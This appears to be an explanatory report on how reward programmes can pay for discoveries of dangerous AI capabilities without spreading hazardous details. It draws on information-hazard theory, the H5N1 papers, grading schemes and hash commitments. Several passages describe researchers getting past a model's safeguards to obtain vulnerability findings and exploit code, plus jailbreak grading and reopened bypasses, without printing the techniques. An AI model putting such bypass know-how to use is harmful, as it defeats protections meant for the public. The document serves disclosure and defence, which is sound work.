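# Rewarding discoveries of dangerous AI capabilities without spreading the hazardous details

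## Why dangerous findings are hard to reward

People who test AI models sometimes discover that a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network or give expert help with a weapon. A finding is such a discovery and the evidence for it. Developers, governments and charitable funders have reasons to pay for findings, since people cannot guard against an ability they don't know about. But the evidence often contains hazardous details, meaning methods, prompts or model outputs that would help someone cause harm. A reward programme therefore has to let the finder prove a claim to a payer, usually through an evaluator who checks it, while revealing the details to as few people as possible.

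### The Fable 5 report

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got round the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had it identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic, an AI company in which Amazon is a major investor, had released Fable 5 on 9 June. Amazon took its report to US officials on the evening of 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies partly on unnamed sources. The next day the government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had given it only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign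 nationals, so it shut both models off for everyone.

Several evaluators then examined the claim. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had seen the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. However, Anthropic was judging a fault in its own product, and the Center's reported verdict concerned the safeguards, not the comparison with weaker models. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been overconfident and should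 have fixed the problem or paused access. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Neither account mentions any payment to the researchers, so the case has a finder and evaluators but no known payer. It also shows how poorly the details can reach the people who need them. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The developer, the party best placed to fix the fault, was working from a report that it believed to be the basis of the order. Amazon could at least reach senior officials by telephone. An independent finder with the same report would have had to decide how much of it to show, and to whom, before anyone had agreed to believe it or pay for it.

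### The disclosure paradox

Arrow (1962) described a version of this problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. A buyer cannot know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then "he has in effect acquired it without cost". If he decides not to pay, he cannot give the information back. Arrow saw that the paradox would disappear if sellers could keep property rights in the use of their information. But he doubted that any law could fully protect something so intangible, because using information productively tends to reveal it.

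*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the paradox with John Harrison, the English clockmaker whose marine chronometer solved the problem of finding longitude at sea. Harrison showed his invention to officials to claim a public reward. They kept changing the conditions, and he waited forty years for his money.

The same paper formalizes the logic in a simple game. A seller holds information worth *v*, a number between 0 and 1 that the buyer cannot observe. The seller discloses a part worth *d*, anywhere from 0 to *v*, and can exploit the rest without the buyer for a fraction *a* of its worth. The buyer will not invest without seeing something. After seeing the disclosed part, the buyer either pays a price *P* for it or takes it without paying. The last two columns show an example in which *v* is 0.8, *a* is 0.5, and the seller either discloses nothing or discloses everything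 at a price of 0.6.

| Outcome | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff | Seller, example | Buyer, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | *P* + *a*(*v* − *d*) | *d* − *P* | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Buyer takes without paying | *a*(*v* − *d*) | *d* | 0 | 0.8 |
| Seller discloses nothing | *a* × *v* | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

At any positive price, the buyer does better by taking the finding without paying, because *d* is larger than *d* − *P*. The seller foresees this and expects to end up with *a*(*v* − *d*), which shrinks as *d* grows. Disclosing only part of the finding doesn't solve the problem. In the example, a seller who reveals a part worth 0.3 as a sample ends up with 0.25, so the best choice is to disclose nothing and keep 0.4. Both sides would have preferred the honest sale, which creates 0.8 in total, but without trust they lose half of that.

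Arrow suggested that buyers might pay for information without seeing it, based on the average value of similar information in the past. This works poorly when sellers have good alternatives. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, sellers can realise 80% of the value alone, and the buyer offers a flat 0.4. Only sellers whose information is worth less than 0.5 will accept, and their information is worth 0.25 on average. The buyer loses money and lowers the offer, which drives away the remaining sellers with the most valuable information. A flat price also attracts people who have found nothing.

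Legal remedies offer limited protection. A non-disclosure agreement protects the seller only if the seller can detect misuse and prove it, which, as Stephenson and colleagues observe, means monitoring every possible use of the information. A patent requires the inventor to publish the invention, so patents are unsuitable for hazardous discoveries. Stephenson and colleagues also cite a 2009 study of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, in which Dushnitsky and Shaver found that many investment relationships never form and gave founders' fear of imitation as a reason.

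Still, the game overstates the difficulty for some markets, because its two players meet only once and the buyer has no reputation to lose. Software companies run bug bounties, in which outsiders hand over the full steps for reproducing a flaw and the company pays them only after confirming it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, described this sequence in a report on AI safety bounties written in the first half of 2023, and noted that such programmes had grown steadily more popular with software companies. Presumably a company that cheated its finders would soon stop hearing from them. Such trust takes many small transactions to build, and it is least useful to a stranger with a single serious finding.

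### What hazard adds

In the baseline game, only the buyer and the seller can gain or lose. But if the details of a dangerous finding leak, the losses fall on people who had no part in the bargain, such as the patients of a hospital whose network an attacker shuts down. Neither party has to account for those losses when agreeing on a price. Even a perfectly enforced contract would not solve this, because it would protect the seller from the buyer but would not protect outsiders. Each additional reader, even an honest evaluator, might also leak the details by losing a laptop or talking too freely.

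Someone who pays for a dangerous finding may only want to know whether it is true, unlike an inventor's customer, who wants the invention itself. A government deciding whether to restrict a model can act on a reliable statement that the model has a certain ability, and learning the method would give its officials another secret to guard. The model's developer, however, usually needs the method in order to block it. Arrow's paradox is somewhat milder for payers who can do without the details, because they cannot steal a method they never receive. But they can still act on the statement without paying for it, and because anyone can invent an alarming claim, they need a way to verify it without seeing the method. Stephenson and colleagues propose letting software agents inspect the secret and bargain over it inside a trusted execution environment, a processor area designed so that even the computer's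 owner cannot read or alter what runs in it.

Hazard also makes a disappointed seller's fallback dangerous. In the original game the fallback is harmless, and Harrison, for example, could have kept his clock in a drawer. But a finder whom a developer ignores can publish the details to win credit or force a repair, or sell them to an attacker, and the programme exists to prevent this. The fraction *a* in the game then depends on what other people would pay for the finding. An attacker may bid more for a dangerous method than any legitimate payer would, so the worst findings could be the hardest to buy.

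There is thin evidence that ignored finders go public. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a short Greek news item, summarises the complaint of a researcher who, with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, had found seven ways past the safeguards of large language models. Two of the seven worked on Anthropic's Claude. The researcher says that Anthropic marked the reports of these two "resolved", that one later worked again with exactly the same prompts, and that the company did not answer further messages. The item does not include Anthropic's side. Sales to attackers would be hidden, and the reason to expect them is that finders have an incentive to sell, not that a case has been documented.

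### How true information does harm

The usual vocabulary for these dangers comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines an information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Four of the types of hazard he describes matter for findings about AI.

A data hazard lies in specific content, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without such detail. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a capable developer needs. He adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible can encourage others to repeat it. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility that is already public. An attacker has countless options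 and limited time, so a hint about which ones deserve effort saves a long search. A signalling hazard arises when an action reveals something about the person who takes it. Bostrom applies this mainly to reputation. Serious researchers may avoid a subject that attracts cranks because they fear being taken for cranks themselves. Finders who report alarming abilities run that risk. By extension, a payer who suddenly hands over a very large sum reveals something about what it has seen.

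Secrecy can also cause harm. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. He recalls that *Spycatcher*, in his view a rather dull book, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. His paper catalogues the harms that information can cause, but he says it does not try to establish how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of open information. The designer of a programme can therefore use it to identify possible harms, but not to decide how much openness to give up.

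### Four layers of a finding

Different parts of a finding carry different hazards, so a single decision to disclose or withhold all of it is too coarse. It helps to separate four layers, all of which are present in the Fable 5 case.

| Layer | In the Fable 5 case | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| That a finding exists | Amazon had told officials about something alarming | Attention, signalling |
| Which model and field it concerns | Fable 5, software security | Attention |
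| How strong the ability is | Whether Fable 5 did more than weaker models could | Idea |
| How to reproduce it | The prompts, the code under study and the model's output | Data |

A payer who will never repair the model usually needs only the first three layers. The developer needs the reproduction steps, and an evaluator usually does too, because evaluators normally confirm that an ability is strong by reproducing it. In its draft scheme for grading jailbreaks (techniques that bypass a model's safeguards), Anthropic likewise scores what an attacker gains separately from how easily the attacker could obtain and use the technique. It notes that a finding can rank high on one measure and low on another.

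Under pressure, people sometimes disclose one layer of a finding to argue about another. In June 2026 the existence of the finding and the name of the model became public almost at once, while the strength of the ability remained in dispute for more than two weeks. Anthropic disclosed a little of the method to argue about the strength, including a one-sentence outline of the technique in its first public statement to show how ordinary it was. Finders who want to prove that an ability is serious will be tempted to do the same with more dangerous details.

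### Four kinds of AI finding

Findings also differ in kind. A measured ability is a test result showing what share of certain tasks the model completes. Much of its value is in the score, which the finder can often report without the hazardous details, although the test tasks and the model's answers may themselves be dangerous.

A dangerous discovery can be an elicitation method, which is a way of prompting, training or equipping a model that brings out an ability it did not show before. The method may also work on other developers' models, so reporting it to a single company can leave most of the risk in place.

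A finding can also be a harmful output, such as working code that exploits a flaw in widely used software. The output stays dangerous even if the developer retrains or withdraws the model, because doing so does nothing about existing copies. The maintainers of the flawed software may need to hear about it first. Anthropic's draft scheme allows a higher grade for a single severe output, even if the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable.

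A safeguard failure lets users reach an ability that the developer already knew about and had tried to block. Such failures range from a trick that unlocks one borderline request to a universal jailbreak, which is a single prompt or technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many forbidden requests. According to Anthropic, testers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June 2026.

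One report can include several kinds of finding. Amazon's report described a safeguard failure and included outputs that might have been harmful, while the public dispute was about a measured ability, specifically whether the model had done anything that weaker models could not. A payer with one price for "a jailbreak" could not have determined the report's value.

### Why an ability is harder to fix than a bug

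Coordinated disclosure, the practice of first telling those who can fix a flaw and later telling the public on an agreed schedule, was developed for software bugs. A bug is a mistake in particular lines of code, which the maker corrects by releasing a patch. As users install the patch, the details of the flaw lose most of their value to attackers. The finder can then publish the finding, get credit and teach others.

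A developer can't remove a model's ability by changing a few lines of code. The ability comes out of training as a whole, and customers often want it. Moussouris made this point about the Amazon report, telling Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the questions ordinary defenders would ask. Developers therefore put barriers around the ability instead. After the report, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests and blocks them. It stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often than before. The model still has the underlying skill, which another technique could reach. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and says software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch. Rethink Priorities already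 expected in 2023 that bounties would do less for AI safety than for cybersecurity, because developers would struggle to fix AI problems quickly.

Other companies' models may have the same ability, in which case one company's fix protects only its own service. A developer that has released a model's weights for download cannot recall the copies. The details of a finding may therefore stay hazardous long after the developer has responded, and the finder has no patch date after which publication is safe. Sometimes the hazard fades even without a fix, because ordinary tools improve until the ability gives an attacker nothing new.

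### The order of steps

Given these difficulties, a reward programme could work in the following order. The finder first grades the hazard and decides who needs to be told, because even the news that a finding exists can attract attention. The finder then seals a dated record before anyone else sees the details, so that a payer cannot later claim to have already known them. An evaluator checks the claim while seeing as little of the hazardous material as the check allows. If the claim holds up, the payer gives the reward on terms announced beforehand, without waiting for publication, so that no finder has to release a dangerous method to earn it. The details come out last, in stages, to readers whose need for them outweighs the risk, and some may never be released.

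## Grading the hazard and deciding who is told

Biologists have had to grade dangerous findings for longer than AI researchers have, and their experience suggests four questions for a finder to answer before telling anyone.

Grading a hazard involves judging how severe the harm would be if a capable person used the details, and how many people could use them. The number of people depends on what else an attacker would need. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes how al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, began an anthrax programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical publications. The large-scale attack he planned never happened. Published details can prompt such a project, but an attacker also needs equipment, skill and time.

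The finder should also ask whether a defence exists, whether defenders need the details to build one, and how soon others would find the same thing. If others would find it in a few weeks, secrecy gains only a few weeks. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He at first vowed to tell no one, but correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments.

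### The H5N1 papers

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told an influenza conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread among ferrets, the animals flu researchers most often use as stand-ins for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had independently reached a similar result, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, as Epstein (2025) recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, but it did not pass from person to person. Fouchier described the altered virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", a remark quoted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. The press reported the result before any official body had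 graded the work, so only the method could still be protected.

The two teams had sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the government on legitimate research that others could misuse, what the journals should do. In December 2011 its members voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. They thought the journals should remove the details others would need to repeat the experiments, though authorised researchers would still receive them. The board had no legal power to enforce this. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause this type of research for 60 days, and the pause eventually lasted a year.

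The board reversed itself within four months. In February a meeting at the World Health Organization produced a letter calling for full publication, signed by 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries. On 29 and 30 March the board considered revised versions of both papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12–6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

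There are two explanations for the reversal. The official one, in a statement reprinted as Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012), is that the board had received clearer manuscripts, advice from influenza experts, unpublished data on the spread of the disease and relevant security information. Ken Berns, a member of the board, gave a more practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*. Berns said that "they couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international mechanism for sending the details to people who needed them and no agency would take on the job. Both explanations may be correct. But if Berns is right, the board gave up its preferred option because nobody had built the channel it required, and some members may still have thought the details too dangerous to print. A reward programme should therefore set up its restricted channel before it needs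 one. (The Paraphrase Project, a study of AI-designed proteins, has since used tiered access for its own details.)

The dispute is also evidence that hazardous findings can be rediscovered. Two teams on different continents had obtained similar results at about the same time, so suppressing one paper would have achieved little. Both teams had finished their experiments before anyone asked whether the results should be public, which left the board with only bad options.

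### US policy in 2026

The United States had no general policy on such research when the dispute began. In March 2012 the government introduced one that required agencies to examine research proposals involving any of 15 dangerous agents and any of seven experimental effects. Epstein notes that the policy would have covered the H5N1 experiments at the proposal stage. Further policies followed in 2014, 2017 and 2024.

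The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaced them. It drops the list of agents and relies on researchers to judge risk. Federal agencies may no longer fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society, including an information hazard. If a project only might produce such a result, an agency can fund it after an independent board reviews it, normally within 90 days. Researchers must certify their own assessments in writing. If work unexpectedly meets the definition, they must stop at once and notify their institution and the funding agency within 24 hours.

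Agencies had until mid-October to set up the review board and until mid-November to issue guidance to institutions. In a 28 July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the National Institutes of Health said that projects it had already flagged would stay paused until it set its own requirements.

The policy does much less about publication. It suggests that journals "could consider" stricter review of papers describing potentially dangerous work, so editors are in roughly the same position as in 2011. It also does not prohibit purely computational research, including work on AI models, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The ban therefore does not cover a finder who shows on a computer that a model can give dangerous biological help, and a reward programme cannot rely on the policy to grade that finding. The White House will convene a group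 to monitor AI in biology.

### Turning answers into a decision

Atanda and colleagues at the research organisation RAND offer a more detailed procedure, using a form with 26 questions in two parts. The first question is whether a project is likely to produce an information hazard. A "no" ends that part of the form, so most projects lose little time. For the others, researchers score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. Reviewers average the scores, adjust them and look up the result in a five-by-five grid.

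The grid sorts projects into four risk levels. At low risk, researchers proceed normally. At intermediate risk, they publish without the hazardous parts, such as the methods or sensitive data. At high risk, they share the results only with selected people who need them, and at critical risk, they do not do the research. For example, a project with a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 2 is intermediate risk.

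Atanda and colleagues warn that the grid is weakest for rare catastrophes, because it puts probabilities of 0.01% and 1% in the same row even though they differ by a factor of a hundred. They recommend estimating the expected harm directly in such cases. That is sensible, but AI findings about mass-casualty weapons are among these cases, and nobody has good probabilities for estimating their expected harm.

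### Biosecurity Data Levels

Grading can also happen before there is a particular finding. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, February 2026), published in *Science*, proposes that governments sort new biological data by how much it could help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels and possible controls for each, with each level adding to the controls of the previous one.

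| Level | Data it covers | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access, with usage logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Users prove their identity |
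| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect humans | Officials approve each use, and work takes place in a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants that are more dangerous than known natural strains, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Officials screen users in advance and monitor them most closely |

In a secure research environment, scientists bring their code to the data and may take out only results that have passed a check. Some evidence suggests that controlling data would work. Developers left viral data out when training two biological AI models, ESM3 and Evo 2, and both did worse on tasks involving viruses. When some of the researchers behind the proposal trained Evo 2 further on human-infecting viruses, its predictions improved, which suggests that leaving data out offers little protection while the data remains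 public.

The levels are based on the assumption that experimental data about what viruses do is more dangerous than their genetic sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and that the levels would need revising if this approach generalises.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, raises a more practical objection. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus bound to human cells, and vaccine makers used the results to choose candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that work might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. The *Science* proposal allows governments to lift restrictions during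 an outbreak, but in January 2020 an expert panel would have had to recognise the emergency before anyone knew its scale, and perhaps before the panel's first meeting.

No one can know what would have happened in 2020 with the controls in place, and the genome itself would probably have been only BDL-1. Still, any exception that needs a meeting can cause delay, so the objection has some force. A reward programme has the same problem when attackers start using a method that the finder is keeping secret. The programme should decide in advance who can release the details to defenders and which events would justify it.

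### How many people can decide to publish

Suppose that ten people know the details of a finding, and that publishing them would do more harm than good. All ten want to do the right thing, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one publishes. For *N* people who each have a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

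Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic member of the group decides for everyone, even if nobody is selfish or biased, and the larger the group, the more optimistic that member is likely to be. In their model, each person's estimate of the value of acting has a random error, typically of about 1. If the true value is −1, each person has roughly a 16% chance of thinking it is positive, so a group of four has about a 50% chance of a wrong release.

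Talking it over can help, but members may have to share the hazardous details to do so. Each member can instead become more cautious without communicating. In one version of the model, a member of a group of two should act only if the estimated benefit is above 0.54, and a member of a group of four only if it is above 1. The group can also appoint one decider or take a majority vote. If the ten people's errors are independent, a majority will wrongly vote to publish only about three times in a million.

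These numbers depend heavily on people making their errors independently. If all ten rely on the same assessment, so that either all of them err or none do, the chance that somebody publishes drops from 40% to 5%, but the chance that a majority votes wrongly rises from almost nothing to 5%. Shared mistakes therefore make the curse milder but voting much less protective. A group that votes should have its members grade the finding separately before they compare answers.

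Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. If defenders need the details and each of ten people has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 40% chance that someone will block a release that should happen. Bostrom and colleagues concede that, under their advice, Daniel Ellsberg probably should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, since most colleagues with the same access presumably opposed it. A finder whom a developer has ignored might fairly cite Ellsberg. An outside appeals body gives such a finder another option to try before publishing alone.

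### How many people can leak by accident

The same formula applies to accidental leaks. The table compares the 5% chance of wrongly publishing with a 2% chance each year that any given person leaks by accident. Both percentages are illustrations, since nobody has measured them for AI findings.

| People who know | At least one wrongly publishes (5% each) | At least one leaks within a year (2% each) |
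|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 5 | 23% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | 18% |
| 20 | 64% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 64% |

Accidental leaks are not independent either. If ten readers keep their copies on one server, a single break-in exposes all of them, and an eleventh copy there adds less risk than the formula predicts. The formula can also understate the risk, because the first people a finder tells are usually careful specialists, while later additions may include assistants, lawyers and press officers with worse habits. Any of them may tell others, so more people may know than the finder has listed. Risk also grows with time, so five people who keep a secret for five years run about the same risk as 25 people who keep it for one.

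The finder should keep a separate list of readers for each layer of the finding. Twenty people might know that a finding exists while only three know how to reproduce it. Before adding anyone to the shorter list, the finder should ask what that person could do with the details that nobody already on the list can do. The finder should ask the same question before giving the details to a government. One expert told Atanda and colleagues that information is very difficult to control once a government has it, even when officials share it only with those who need to know.

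### A grading sheet for AI findings

The four questions fit on one page, and a finder can answer them in about an hour. The categories below adapt the biosecurity practice to AI, and no programme has yet tested them.

| Question | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity: what is the worst realistic harm? | Losses that victims can recover | Serious harm to many people | Mass casualties or long failures of essential services |
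| Users: who could act on the details? | Experts who could already do it unaided | People with some training and modest means | Almost anyone who can use the model |
| Defence: what would stop them? | A fix that is already in place | A partial fix, or one that will take weeks | Nothing known |
| Rediscovery: when will others find it? | In a year or more | In some months | Within weeks, or they already have |

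The grade should depend mainly on severity, because averaging the answers can hide an extreme one. At low severity the finder can use the developer's ordinary reporting channel. At medium severity the payer learns what the model can do, and only the developer and an evaluator receive the steps for reproducing it. At high severity, unless the answers on users and defence are both low, the finder stops experimenting and tells one contact that a finding exists and what field it concerns. The two agree on a secure channel before the finder shares any details. If the finder doesn't know an answer, it counts as high until someone qualified supplies one.

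How soon others are likely to discover the same capability determines when people are told about it, but doesn't change its hazard grade. If others are likely to find it within weeks, secrecy is less useful and defenders need to know sooner.

Judging how much a capability helps users often requires a comparison with weaker models. In the Fable 5 case, that comparison came only after Amazon had gone to the government. A finder can prevent much of that kind of dispute by running the same tasks on an older model before reporting. This takes little effort and doesn't require telling anyone about the discovery.

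### How grading goes wrong

Graders have a reason to err on the side of secrecy, because people will blame them for a disaster but seldom for a delay. Critics see this danger in the new US policy on risky pathogen research. The American Society for Microbiology complained that the policy's broad categories would hold back work on infectious disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Even some supporters of tighter rules fear that its vague wording will confuse researchers, as SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes. Bloomfield and colleagues write that committees at the National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may see genetic data, with little chance of appeal. They want guaranteed deadlines and a neutral body to hear appeals. A grade's restrictions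 could also expire on a set date unless someone gives a reason to renew them.

A finder whose reward rises with severity has a financial reason to exaggerate, and a developer has one to play the finding down, so neither should decide the final grade. The US policy lets its review board audit up to 25% of the cases each year in which researchers reported no danger. A reward programme could check a sample of its low grades in the same way.

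Many graders also lack the expertise for some of the questions. The RAND form includes questions about export controls and tracing misuse to a culprit, and Atanda and colleagues accept "I don't know" as an answer because researchers may not know these subjects well enough. With AI findings, someone skilled at getting past safeguards may have no idea whether a model's answer about a virus is correct, while a virologist may not know whether an older model would have given the same answer. It is safer to give each expert only the questions they can answer and the least material needed to answer them.

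The grading notes can also be hazardous. On the RAND form, researchers describe the worrying information, the harm it could do and the people who might exploit it. An attacker could learn where to look from a completed form, even if it omitted the method. Grading notes also circulate among reviewers. Under the US policy, a project that might prove dangerous goes to an institutional committee of at least five people, then to the funding agency and then to the review board. If each reader has a 2% chance of leaking the notes within a year, a five-person committee alone adds about a 10% chance of a leak. The sheet that circulates should therefore contain only the grades and a code name for the finding. Any explanation that depends on the method should go in a separate file, which the finder protects as carefully as the finding itself.

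## Sealing a dated record of the finding

Before telling a payer anything, the finder seals a dated record of the finding, in case the payer later claims to have known already. This record, called a commitment, fixes what the finder knew without revealing it, and other people can check it once the finder opens it. It also helps settle disputes when people have independently made the same discovery, which AI is making more common. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different people are increasingly finding the same software flaws, which is one reason the company will shorten its embargoes from January 2027.

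### How a commitment works

The usual tool is a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, while a file that differs by a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct an unknown file from its hash. A finder uses the function as follows:

1. Write the report, including the finder's name, the model and version, the claim, the evidence and the steps for reproducing it.
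2. Add a salt, which is a long random string.
3. Run a standard hash function on the report and the salt together.
4. Publish the hash where someone independent will date it, and keep the report and the salt secret.
5. Later, give the report and the salt to whoever needs to check them. That person computes the hash again and compares it with the published one.

The finder publishes *c* = *H*(*r*, *m*), where *H* is the hash function, *r* the salt and *m* the report. The commitment is hiding if nobody can work out anything about *m* from *c*, which protects the finder and the public. It is binding if the finder cannot produce a different report and salt that give the same *c*, which protects the payer.

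To break the binding property, a dishonest finder would have to prepare two reports with the same hash and decide later which one to reveal. For a hash of *n* bits, an ordinary search for such a pair takes about 2^(*n*/2) attempts. A 224-bit hash would take 2^112 attempts and a 512-bit hash 2^256, both far too many to carry out.

A finder can also seal parts of a finding as separate hashes, each with its own salt. The finder can then reveal the claim without revealing the method. This suits dangerous findings, because a finder may want credit for showing that a model has an ability long before it is safe to publish the method.

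### Why the salt matters

A hash alone hides a long, unpredictable report well but not a short claim, because an attacker can hash plausible wordings of the claim and look for a match. If the sealed text is one sentence naming a model and a dangerous task, the attacker might list a million plausible wordings. A computer that tests a billion hashes a second would check them all in a millisecond, and a match would reveal the claim.

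With a salt, the attacker has to guess the random string as well. A 256-bit salt has 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77, so the same computer would need more than 10^60 years to try them all with a single guess at the wording.

The salt has to be truly random. CodeHawks, a site where programmers compete to find faults in code, ran a beginners' exercise on a rock-paper-scissors game in which each player seals a move before seeing the other's. CodeHawks' *Weak randomness in commit-reveal scheme could lead to attacker revealing moves* (2025) points out that players might choose salts such as "secret" or "123". An opponent with a list of 10,000 common passwords would have only 30,000 combinations of move and salt to test.

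Each commitment also needs a fresh salt, since opening one record would otherwise reveal the salt for all the others. The finder should store the salt apart from the report, so that someone who steals only the report can't prove to a buyer that it matches the public hash. A finder who loses the salt can't prove the match either, so it is worth leaving a copy with someone trustworthy.

### What a commitment does not prove

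A commitment does not show that the sealed claim is true. In April 2026, Anthropic researchers published 15 hashes to support their account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. They could describe very few of the flaws because more than 99% were still unpatched. In a footnote to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) concede that the sealed files "could be empty". Readers cannot tell whether the files contain anything until they are opened or an evaluator reports on them. In some cases, though, a zero-knowledge proof can establish a fact about a sealed text without opening it.

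A commitment also does not show who made the discovery. CodeHawks' *Weak Commit Hash Scheme (Front-Running Risk)* (2025) describes a simple version of this problem in the same game, where the sealed text did not include the player's identity. Anyone could copy a published hash, post it as their own, wait for the real author to reveal the file behind it, and then present the same file. Including a name in the sealed report prevents this, but it does not stop someone from stealing a colleague's finding and sealing it under their own name.

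The finder may also have sealed contradictory claims. Someone who wants to look prescient about ten yes-or-no questions can seal all 1,024 possible sets of answers and later open only the correct one. The hash function doesn't prevent this. A programme needs a list of every commitment a finder has made, with entries that nobody can delete, so that the payer can ask about the unopened ones. The trick works best for bare claims, because a finder can't produce a working demonstration by covering every possibility. Payers should therefore give much more weight to sealed evidence than to sealed assertions.

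### Getting an independent date

A hash doesn't show when it was computed. A finder can compute one today and write last year's date beside it, so someone else has to supply the date. Posting the hash to a public mailing list is often enough, because many subscribers receive a dated copy.

CW&T's *How to verify a record*, the instructions for a public registry, describes a sturdier method. The registry combines its hashes into a Merkle tree by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single value, the root, remains. It then timestamps the root on the Bitcoin blockchain through OpenTimestamps. Thousands of computers keep copies of the blockchain, so the date does not depend on the registry's honesty or survival. To prove that a hash was in a tree of 7,000, its owner needs to keep only about 13 other hashes.

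A timestamp proves that the record existed by a certain date, but the discovery could be much older. Finders should therefore seal a record early and seal a new one as the evidence grows. Payers can use the same method. If a developer seals its internal findings as it makes them, it can later show a finder the matching record to support a claim that it already knew.

### Anthropic's disclosure ledger

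Anthropic (2026) has used commitments on a large scale for the vulnerabilities its models find in open-source software. On 2 November 2026, the ledger on its disclosure dashboard held 7,349 entries, each a SHA-3-512 hash of one finding's details. The dashboard had apparently not been updated again by 30 November, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) repeated its main totals that day.

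A row gains detail as a finding moves through the process. The maintainers in the table are the people who look after the affected software.

| Stage | What the row shows |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has not yet told the maintainers | Hash and commitment date |
| Anthropic has sent its report | Also the status, severity ratings and discovery date |
| The embargo has ended | Also the finding's identifier, the project and the class of bug |
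| Anthropic withdraws the entry before revealing the finding | Hash and commitment date, struck through and marked as withdrawn |
| Anthropic withdraws the entry after revealing the finding | Identifier and public advisories, with the date of withdrawal and the reason |

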